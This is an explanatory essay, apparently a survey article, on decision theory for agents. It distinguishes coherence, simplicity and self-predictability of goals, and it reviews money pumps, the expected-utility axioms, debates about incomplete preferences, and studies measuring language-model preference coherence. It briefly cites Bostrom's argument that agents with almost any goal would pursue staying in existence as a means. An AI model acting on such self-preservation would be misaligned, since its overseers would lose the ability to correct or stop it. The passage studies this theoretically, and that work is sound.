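# Coherence, simplicity and self-predictability as distinct properties of an agent's goals

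## Three different questions about an agent's goals

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices and describes the agent largely through its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean anything capable of deliberation and action. Usually that is an individual person, though economists apply the theory to firms and computer scientists apply it to programs. Coherence is how consistent an agent's preferences are with one another, simplicity is how briefly its goals can be described, and self-predictability is how accurately and easily it can forecast its own actions. Writers discussing ideal or highly capable agents often switch between these properties without saying so.

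### A small agent and some fruit

To introduce the vocabulary, we can use a simple agent that finds a bowl every morning and takes one piece of fruit from it. The bowl may hold an apple, an orange, a pear or any combination of these. An *outcome* is whatever the agent's preferences rank, and this agent has three: getting the apple, getting the orange and getting the pear. In other problems, the outcomes are states of the world, lotteries or whole histories.

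A *preference* is a comparison, so rating an apple above an orange is a preference, but just liking apples is not. A preference also belongs to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates the statement that an agent prefers X to Y from the impersonal claim that X is better. Suppose an agent prefers the apple to the orange, the orange to the pear, and the apple to the pear. Theorists disagree about what such facts consist in. Many economists treat a preference as only a pattern in choices, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choices. The two views differ when an agent has no view about oranges against pears but grabs one because it has to eat something. On the economists' view the agent has a preference between the two fruits, and on the philosophers' view it has none.

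A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. "Take the apple if there is one, otherwise the orange, otherwise the pear" is a policy because it covers every bowl of fruit the agent could encounter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Under this definition, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the orange and the pear also has a policy. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) lets the rule depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far. This covers an agent that never eats the same fruit two days in a row, whose choice can't be predicted from the bowl alone.

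A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For this agent, apple, orange and pear could get 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a standard result set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A.

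Utilities represent more than the order of an agent's preferences once the agent also ranks lotteries. If the apple, orange and pear have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, an even chance of the apple or the pear averages 2, the same as the orange. If the utilities are 100, 7 and 0, the lottery averages 50 and the agent prefers it to the orange. Two utility functions can therefore rank the fruit identically but rank lotteries over the fruit differently. To choose between the functions, we find the odds at which the agent is indifferent between the orange and the lottery. If it is indifferent when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of the apple and a one-quarter chance of the pear, then setting the pear at 0 and the apple at 1 puts the orange at 3/4. Setting the pear at 1 and the apple at 5 would put the orange at 4 and represent the same preferences, because the zero point and the unit are a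 matter of choice, as they are for temperature. An agent that always ranks lotteries by this probability-weighted average maximises expected utility. Economists once used "utility" to mean an amount of enjoyment, but in the modern theory the numbers are derived from the agent's preferences and only represent those preferences.

The last term, *final goal*, means something an agent wants for its own sake. The agent may drag a chair across the kitchen to reach the bowl, but it wants the chair there only as a means of getting the fruit. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the fruit a final goal and moving the chair an instrumental one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws the same distinction, using "terminal" for "final", and adds that a goal may not be explicitly stated, so observers have to infer it from behaviour. "Get the best fruit available" could therefore be the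 agent's final goal even if nobody had written it anywhere in the agent. Theorists often write a final goal as a utility function, which is convenient but causes some of the problems described below.

### Three questions to put to it

One question is whether the agent's preferences fit together. As described, they do. If it instead preferred the pear to the apple, while still preferring the apple to the orange and the orange to the pear, each preference would be reasonable on its own, but the three would not fit together. Whichever fruit the agent took from a bowl containing all three, it would pass over one it liked better. No utility function could represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the orange's, the orange's higher than the pear's, and the pear's higher than the apple's. A trader could charge the agent a little for each swap around this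 circle, which is the idea behind the money pump.

Coherence rules out most of the agent's deterministic policies. The agent has a real choice with four of the possible bowls, the three with two fruits and the one with all three, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 such policies. Only six of them match a strict ranking of the fruits, one for each possible order. Coherence constrains how preferences relate to each other but doesn't limit their content, so an agent that ranks the pear first and the apple last is as coherent as one with the opposite ranking.

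An agent's preferences among three fruits can be stated in five words, "apple, then orange, then pear." If the apple is red and the pear is green, "the redder the better" gives the same ranking in four. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the word count is a property of the statement. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) builds a general account on this point, using the distinction from linguistics between an expression's form and its meaning. On this account, a utility function or a reward is form, and the preference ordering it represents is its meaning, so two different utility functions mean the same thing when they order everything the same way.

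The choice of form can still matter in practice. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a person can aim to eat out less or to cook at home more. The two goals are nearly equivalent, but the second is easier to start planning from, because it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho also remark that accounts of preference have so far included little about description length.

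The length of a statement describes the preferences themselves only if we fix a language and take the shortest statement in it. The economist Mandler takes a similar approach, using yes-or-no criteria applied in order of priority. He defines the "intrinsic length" of a preference as the smallest number of criteria that reproduces it. The fruit agent needs two criteria, first whether the fruit is an apple and then, if it isn't, whether it is an orange. An agent that wants an apple and is indifferent between the other two needs only one. Both agents have complete and transitive preferences, so they are equally coherent despite the difference in length.

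An agent is self-predictable if it can say now what it will do later. Suppose it predicts each evening which fruit it will take from a bowl the next morning. Even if it knows its own tastes perfectly, it may predict "apple" and find only pears. "The apple, if there is one" would have been correct, and "some fruit" would be correct every day, so its accuracy depends on how much detail the prediction must include. Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the agent predicts, because tastes change over time.

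The slip tests how well the agent's forecast matches its act, and this can change even when the goal doesn't. If someone tells the agent each evening what tomorrow's bowl will hold, its forecasts improve at once. The information changes its *world-model*, the concepts and beliefs with which it represents the world. Its preferences stay the same and take just as many words to state. Similarly, giving a speaker a new word for a colour may shorten the description of the goal without changing the agent.

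### Why people run the three together

One reason is the familiar picture of an ideal agent that pursues a single clear purpose without wavering. Bostrom gives extreme examples of possible artificial minds. One wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, another to calculate the decimal places of pi, and another to maximize the number of paperclips. Each goal can be stated in a few words. If the agent ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, its preferences cannot be circular, because numbers have a fixed order. And anyone who hears the goal feels able to predict what the agent will do next, and assumes that the agent can predict this too. Because the same example has all three properties, it gives readers no reason to distinguish them.

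Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, then treats predicting an agent's behaviour as a separate problem and lists three ways to approach it. An observer might know which goal the designers managed to build in. If the system began as a copy of a human mind, the observer might expect it to keep human motives. Or the observer might reason from means that serve almost any goal, such as staying in existence. This third method requires almost no knowledge of the final goal, which suggests that predicting an agent is not just a matter of knowing what it wants. All three methods concern prediction by an outside observer, which is a different question from whether an agent can predict itself.

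A person can care about music, gardening and a few friends without contradicting themselves, so long as they can rank the available combinations. Isaiah Berlin's essay "The Hedgehog and the Fox", as summarised by the website Contemporary Thinkers, divides thinkers into hedgehogs, who relate everything to one organising principle, and foxes, who pursue many ends, "often unrelated and even contradictory". That phrase makes it easy to associate having many ends with having contradictory ones. According to Reidy, John Rawls considered and rejected the related claim that a rational person needs one dominant end to which all the others are subordinate.

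Formal theory also makes these three properties easy to confuse, because one object, the utility function, has several roles. In the utility-maximising model that Levine describes, an agent has a world-model and a utility function, and adopts the policy with the highest expected utility. The function represents the agent's coherent preferences, serves as the theorist's statement of its goal and, together with the world-model, determines its behaviour. Levine also cites Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating something as having beliefs and goals because doing so helps to describe and predict it. Someone used to the utility-maximising model can easily assume that an agent with a utility function has a goal one can state and behaviour one can predict. But the model assumes unlimited computing power, which Levine considers a serious drawback. An agent with less may have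 a definite utility function and still be unable to work out which act maximises expected utility until it has to choose, or even then.

Ordinary words also blur these questions. Merriam-Webster includes "free from variation or contradiction" in a single definition of *consistent*, although an agent that alternates apples and oranges by a fixed plan varies every day without contradicting itself. Dictionary.com's entry for *consistent* covers being free of self-contradiction, keeping constantly to the same principles, and holding firmly together. Calling someone a consistent eater of apples might therefore be a remark about their preferences, the one rule they live by, or what they will eat next. Similarly, *make sense* can mean either that something is understandable or that it is reasonable or wise, so agreeing that behaviour makes sense because it is easy to follow does not imply agreeing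 that it is well chosen.

"Principled" is the most instructive of these words because a well-known example separates its meanings. A dinner guest offered the last apple in a basket politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple had there been two. This violates a standard condition on choice, that removing an option the agent did not choose should not change the choice. Removing the second apple makes the guest switch from an apple to nothing. Yet the guest follows one short rule, never take the last piece, and could have announced both choices in advance. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew the radical conclusion that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking outside the choices to the objectives, values or norms behind them.

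Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, accept the point about norms but keep most of the theory. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an item that the norm forbids choosing from it. A choice then only has to be at least as good as the permitted items on the menu. If the list forbids taking the apple from the menu "one apple or nothing", the guest's behaviour fits a preference for apples over nothing. An empty list gives the older theory. Another repair is to count "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there are more" as different outcomes. Either repair seems reasonable for the polite guest. With either one, whether the guest counts as consistent depends partly on how the theorist describes the options, and calling the guest principled does not settle how to describe them.

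An argument for one of these properties does not by itself establish the others. Showing that an agent with circular preferences can lose money does not show that a capable agent's goal will be short to state, or that the agent will know what it will do next. Two popular lines of thought need those further steps. One holds that an agent trying to understand itself would come to favour all three properties, and the other that capable agents acquire compact utility functions, meaning ones with a short description.

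## Coherence: what a money pump tests

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay at least 1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash. A trader offers it C in exchange for A plus 1, then B for C plus 1, and finally A for B plus 1. The agent accepts each offer and ends with A and 7 in cash, having lost 3. If the agent's preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat the cycle.

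A *money pump* is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Here the agent prefers the A and 10 it started with to the A and 7 it ends with, whatever the trader thinks of A, B and C. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such pumps to defend expected utility theory. In its version, the agent makes the first two swaps for free and pays a small sum only for the last.

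The pump works only if the agent considers each offer separately, since an agent that foresees all three might refuse the first. The agent must also care about the money and get nothing else from the trades. If it enjoys trading, the enjoyment may be worth the 3 it paid. Whether it has lost anything depends on what it cares about, so the test always relies on some description of the outcomes.

### Four axioms and a theorem

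People use "coherent" in a weaker and a stricter sense. In the weaker sense, an agent is coherent if no money pump works on it. In the stricter sense, its preferences must also be those of an agent that maximises expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what the stricter sense requires. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries and has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same two conditions that guarantee a utility function for a finite set of outcomes, now applied to lotteries. The other two are new:

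- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers lottery L to M and M to N, then some mix of L and N is better than M, and some other mix of L and N is worse than M.
- *Independence*: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x), where L(x) is the probability that L gives outcome x. The converse also holds. As Levine states the theorem, u is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point, so we can replace it with au + b for any positive a.

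The fruit agent's utilities were 1 for the apple, 3/4 for the orange and 0 for the pear. If the axioms hold, these utilities determine its preference between any two lotteries over the fruit, even lotteries it has never thought about. For example, a 40% chance of an apple and a 60% chance of an orange has an average utility of 0.85, while a 90% chance of an apple and a 10% chance of a pear has an average of 0.9, so the agent prefers the second lottery.

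Each axiom relates how the agent ranks some lotteries to how it ranks others. None limits how long a description of the agent's goal has to be. An agent could assign a random utility to each of a million outcomes and satisfy all four axioms, although stating its goal would take a description about as long as the full table of utilities. The axioms also don't require the agent to predict anything. It can rank the lotteries without any idea which ones it will face tomorrow or what it will do when it faces them.

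### Which axioms the pumps support

Pumps work best against cycles, as with A, B and C. They also work fairly well against violations of independence. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to an orange, but prefers the ticket "orange on heads, pear on tails" to the ticket "apple on heads, pear on tails". It holds the apple ticket and pays 1 to exchange it for the orange ticket. If the coin lands tails, it gets the pear it would have got anyway and is 1 poorer. If the coin lands heads, it gets an orange and pays another 1 to exchange it for an apple, so it ends up with what the original ticket would have given it but is 2 poorer.

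An agent that satisfies independence can't be money-pumped, and the essay *Money pumping* gives a short proof. Whenever such an agent swaps a lottery for one it prefers, at least one result of the draw leaves it with something strictly better than it would have had. So no series of deals that the agent accepts is certain to bring it back to where it started.

Continuity is harder to defend with a money pump. An agent might compare lotteries by the chance of an apple and consider the chance of an orange only to break ties. Such an agent prefers an orange to a pear, but it also prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of an apple, with a pear otherwise, to a certain orange. If the apple has utility 1 and the pear 0, the orange's utility must be above zero but below every positive number, which is impossible. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that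 continuity excludes them. But the agent's ranking has no cycles, so a trader has few ways to exploit it. Gustafsson claims compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but a weaker case for continuity.

### Thornley's objection

Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim than Gustafsson's. They say there are "coherence theorems" proving that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers argue that highly capable agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and so will maximise expected utility.

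The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no such theorem exists, and reviews the usual candidates. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey show that certain axioms on preferences are equivalent to maximising expected utility, but none of them is about losses or dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems are about sure losses from bets, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it proves that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is part of what the argument needed to establish.

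Money pump arguments link preferences to losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses when it faces a series of offers. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject the conclusion without making a mathematical mistake.

Levine (2026) still introduces von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a "coherence theorem", then gives the pressure on exploitable agents as a further reason to expect utility maximisers. Separating the two points this way seems reasonable. Thornley's objection counts only against the idea that mathematics alone settles whether to expect utility maximisers, so it leaves the argument from pressure open.

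### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's objection is strongest against completeness. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant being indifferent, a utility function would have to give anchovy the same number as both pepperoni and mushroom. It then couldn't put pepperoni above mushroom, so no utility function represents these preferences.

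The agent has what philosophers call a *preferential gap*. A small bonus distinguishes a gap from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pizzas will prefer whichever one comes with an extra dollar. An agent with a gap may still have no preference after the dollar is added, just as someone torn between two careers will still be torn if one pays slightly more. Both agents will pick something if they have to, so always picking something doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete.

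To pump this agent, we give it the pepperoni and offer anchovy in exchange. The agent has no preference against this swap, so it may accept. We then offer mushroom for the anchovy, which it may also accept. If it accepts both, it ends up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni, which it prefers. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, however, it could have refused either swap without going against its preferences.

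Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up the pepperoni, the agent keeps the anchovy and refuses the mushroom. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy. The policy would make it act against its preferences only if every remaining option were worse than one it had turned down. An agent that knows the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one would avoid that situation. The remedy therefore works only if the agent knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences.

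In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen turns the idea into a general choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves theorems about it. At each point the agent considers the plans still open to it and keeps those that its preferences allow. It may follow any of these that was not strictly worse than another plan at an earlier point. The pizza agent starts with three plans: keep the pepperoni, stop at anchovy, or go on to mushroom. Mushroom is worse than pepperoni at the start, so the rule excludes it, even after the pepperoni is gone. The other two plans remain acceptable.

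Petersen adapts a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley to test what an agent's preferences allow at a given moment. The agent discards every option that is strictly worse than another, then every option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Its preferences need only be Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires no more than Suzumura consistency.

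Petersen separates money pumps that force a loss from those that merely permit one. When there is no uncertainty, a Suzumura-consistent agent is safe from forcing pumps even if it never looks ahead. Dynamic Strong Maximality, which adds memory of earlier options to Bradley's original rule, also protects the agent from pumps that merely permit a loss. If the agent follows whichever plan looks best at each step, the proof holds under certainty, and under uncertainty as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent works backwards from its own later choices, the proof doesn't need that condition. Bradley's rule without the added memory does not give this protection, even when the agent reasons backwards.

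### What defenders of completeness say

Petersen set out to refute John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that agents with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies. Another worry, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, is that after enough decisions under the rule, the agent might behave as if its preferences were complete. For example, once the pizza agent has given up pepperoni, it reliably keeps anchovy over mushroom, just as if it preferred anchovy.

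Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them arbitrarily. We can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred that option all along, since both were acceptable at the start. Petersen also proves limits on completion for agents that don't know what choices are coming. If no new options appear, no completion takes place. If new ones do appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how much completion can occur.

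Critics respond that this only moves the completion to the first moment, when the agent settles on a plan. They have a point if the aim is to predict the agent after that moment. But the agent still can't be money-pumped, because it loses nothing it cares about.

Another reply is that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, we could build an equally capable one with complete preferences, which would often be simpler because it needs no special rule and no memory of refused offers. This may well be true, and it might persuade a designer. But it is an argument from simplicity, and it doesn't show that an agent with gaps would suffer losses.

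Money pumps therefore give good support to the ban on cycles of strict preference, but rather poor support to completeness. This also weakens the case for the other three axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's pumps for them all assume complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept this criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task, without a single utility function covering everything.

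### A cycle without a trader

All these pumps involve a trader who can exchange one thing for another at will, and most agents never meet such a trader. We can remove the trader from the argument by treating a preference as a step in deliberation. An agent then prefers A to B if it switches its plan from B to A when it thinks of A.

Suppose the agent with circular preferences is deciding what to do and its current plan is A. It thinks of C, prefers it and switches. It thinks of B and switches again, then remembers A and switches back. It has paid nobody, but it has used up time and may keep doing so. If it treated the three as equally good, it could pick one, or spend the time looking for some D that is better than all of them. This reading also covers preferences that no trader could exploit. For example, an agent can prefer that a distant planet has life on it, although nobody can offer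 to change whether it does.

The argument depends on an assumption about when the agent stops thinking. If it stops only when no plan it can think of beats its current one, cyclic preferences keep it thinking forever. If it goes through its list of plans once, keeping the better plan at each comparison, it finishes on time, but its choice depends on the order of the list. It ends with C if the order is A, B, C, and with A if the order is C, B, A.

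This reading doesn't support completeness either. The pizza agent switches only when it prefers the alternative, so it never gives up pepperoni, and if it starts with mushroom it switches once, to pepperoni. It can't get stuck in a loop, because its strict preferences contain no cycle. Deliberation and the money pumps therefore support the same modest requirement, that strict preferences contain no cycles.

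### Any behaviour maximises something

If an outcome is defined as a whole history, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end, then every agent appears to be coherent, which would make coherence an empty requirement. For any policy that fixes one action for each situation, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always follows the policy and 0 to all others. Following the policy then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible. This construction works for an agent that plays chess, one that stays motionless and one that twitches on the floor.

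*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) credits the point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah and applies it to a traveller. The traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are cities, the traveller has gone round a cycle and is $150 poorer, but if outcomes are histories, the traveller may simply rank this round trip above every other history. Likewise, the agent that lost 3 to the trader is coherent if it ranks its own history of trades above every other.

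This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms concern the agent's preferences over all lotteries, including those it never faces, and an agent could have circular preferences over histories. But only one history takes place, so an observer who sees only behaviour will never detect the circularity. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes from this that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense.

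A test of coherence can rule out behaviour only if we restrict what counts as an outcome. One option is to count only the state of the world at a single moment. The traveller then fails the test, but so do people with sensible goals. Someone may want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single moment that contains the evidence of whether this happened. Someone else may want to play a song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of the rest.

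Momentary states are also too fine-grained. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip, so never returns to the same state. The trip counts as a cycle only if we ignore these differences. One proposal is to group histories together when no person or other optimising process would care about the difference. An agent that twitches randomly could then no longer be said to aim at exactly that pattern of twitches. This gives the test some content, but only by relying on facts about what people and other optimisers care about, which the axioms don't supply. The same difficulty arose with Sen's polite guest, where the verdict depended on whether "the last apple" was a separate option.

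The 2019 essay concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to speak of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. Its author later added a note saying they were no longer confident in the essay's two definitions of outcomes but still held its broad conclusion. Others would keep histories as the outcomes but count a utility function as an explanation of behaviour only if it is short. That restriction also works, but it makes simplicity a separate assumption, since no money pump shows that an agent's utility function must be short.

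### Measuring coherence in people

In practice, researchers measure coherence by choosing the outcomes themselves and then looking for contradictions. Economists who study people often use purchases. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $9 on Monday, so Monday's choice suggests the shopper prefers the basket with more pears. But Monday's basket would have cost only $9 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice suggests the opposite.

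An index named after the economist Sydney Afriat measures how serious such a contradiction is by how far we must shrink the budgets before it disappears. Here we have to shrink them to 9 out of 12, so the shopper scores 0.75. A shopper without contradictions scores 1. The index allows for small slips and doesn't require anyone to state a goal. According to a summary in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human subjects on tasks of this general kind.

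### Utility Engineering

Most tests of language models ask for direct comparisons. For the best-known, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two states they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

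The answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility and a spread around it. The predicted chance that a language model picks x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where μ is the average, σ² is the variance and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 1/2, the language model is predicted to pick the first about 84% of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict comparisons that weren't used to fit them, the more coherent the preferences are.

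Larger models did better on almost every measure. Their choices fitted a utility function more closely, and the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a lottery's utility came closer to the average utility of its prizes as models grew. This result bears most directly on the stricter sense of coherence.

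Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They measured how decisively a model chose and whether it chose the same way under different wordings. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, and a wavering answer could come from either a gap or indifference. The researchers acknowledge that decisiveness alone might reflect a random arrangement of preferences.

They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. Guessing from a long list of paintings would match far less often, but the utilities still don't explain many of the choices.

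They also found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent values a sum at its amount divided by one plus the delay in months. It will take $1,000 today over $1,400 next month, because 1,400/2 is only 700. If both dates are a year further away, it prefers the $1,400, because 1,400/14 is more than 1,000/13. Its preferences are coherent on any given day but reverse as the dates approach, so a test at a single moment won't detect the reversal.

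### Later tests of language models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the main measurement on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including countries and public policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. It also reports that some models choose between nearly identical options by position, which suggests that part of their apparent preference is a habit of choosing A or B.

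Models' moral choices are less coherent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each answered 12 sets of moral dilemmas. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking of moral principles, and only 8 did so decisively, with the model choosing the same way at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 fitting it decisively.

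*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Utility Engineering. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders. When asked whom to sacrifice, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

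Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise around one ranking could explain such results. Under the kind of noise they tested, a model that picks i over j and j over k at least half the time must pick i over k at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to need nearly five rankings for the moral dilemmas, though in simulations the method was reliable only up to four. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

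This rule is stricter than the absence of cycles, and Mazeika and colleagues' model can break it. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The first two utilities hardly vary, while the third has a standard deviation of 2. The first outcome beats the second almost every time but beats the third only 84% of the time. This breaks the rule even though a single ranking by average utility produced all the choices. Cycles like the one with the athlete are therefore better evidence against a single utility function than the overall count of violations. Both groups may be right about their own material, since one compared widely different states of the world and the other compared many similar items.

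Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the estimates. This shows inconsistency in the models' judgements about someone else's preferences, but the study did not test the models' own preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the utilities affect anything besides the answers used to measure them. They told a model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high for half the texts and low for the other half. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the model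 to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the model could do better work and the judges could recognise it. A model's choices between outcomes can therefore be highly coherent and still be a poor guide to how well it will work for them.

### The "hot mess" and another kind of incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure something different from Utility Engineering. They give a model the same question many times and split its average error into bias, which comes from being wrong in the same way each time, and variance, which comes from answering differently each time. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. They report that AI models often become more incoherent in this sense as they reason for longer, and sometimes as they get larger. Because the measures differ, this finding does not necessarily contradict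 Utility Engineering.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and we measure squared error. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its squared error is also 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A third model that alternates between 9 and 11 has a squared error of only 1, but its error-incoherence is also 1 because the measure depends on how the error divides between bias and variance, not on how large it is.

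Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, they took at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that drew longer reasoning. The same was true of longer attempts at a single question compared with shorter ones. As Qwen3 models grew, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected from statistics.

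*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It concedes that its tasks had clear targets and little risk of rewarding the wrong thing, and that bias would probably matter more where training does reward the wrong thing. The critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the ordinary meaning. The conference abstract uses "incoherence" where the full text uses "error-incoherence", which makes it easy to switch between the two meanings.

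The objection about the word is correct. Suppose an agent, unlike the fruit agent, is indifferent between an orange and a pear and tosses a coin to choose. Its choices vary from day to day, yet they fit a utility function perfectly. If someone has decided that the orange is the right answer, the agent's errors have considerable variance. An agent with circular preferences can make the same choice every time it is offered the same two items. None of its errors then come from variance, but a trader can repeatedly take its money. Error-incoherence also requires a correct answer set by someone else, whereas a money pump tests the agent only against its own preferences.

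## Simplicity: how long the shortest description is

Whether an agent can be money-pumped does not depend on how long its preferences take to describe, so simplicity needs a separate measure. The usual one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. We write it K(x), where x is anything we can encode as a string of symbols, such as a table of utilities or a list of instructions. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced the measure independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness.

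### The shortest program

Bédard gives the example of sending someone the first ten billion digits of pi. At 4 bits per digit, this takes 40 billion bits. The digits appear about equally often, so giving common digits shorter codes hardly helps. But a short program can compute the digits from 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) and print them, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Ten billion rolls of a ten-sided die would look much the same, but almost certainly no program much shorter than an efficient list of the results could print them.

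The length depends on the programming language. Suppose a string's shortest Python program is 5,000 bits long, and we can write a Python interpreter in LISP, an older language, in 2,000 bits. Putting the interpreter in front of the Python program gives a LISP program of about 7,000 bits for the same string. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string, so no string needs more than about 2,000 extra bits in LISP. A LISP interpreter written in Python limits the difference in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then

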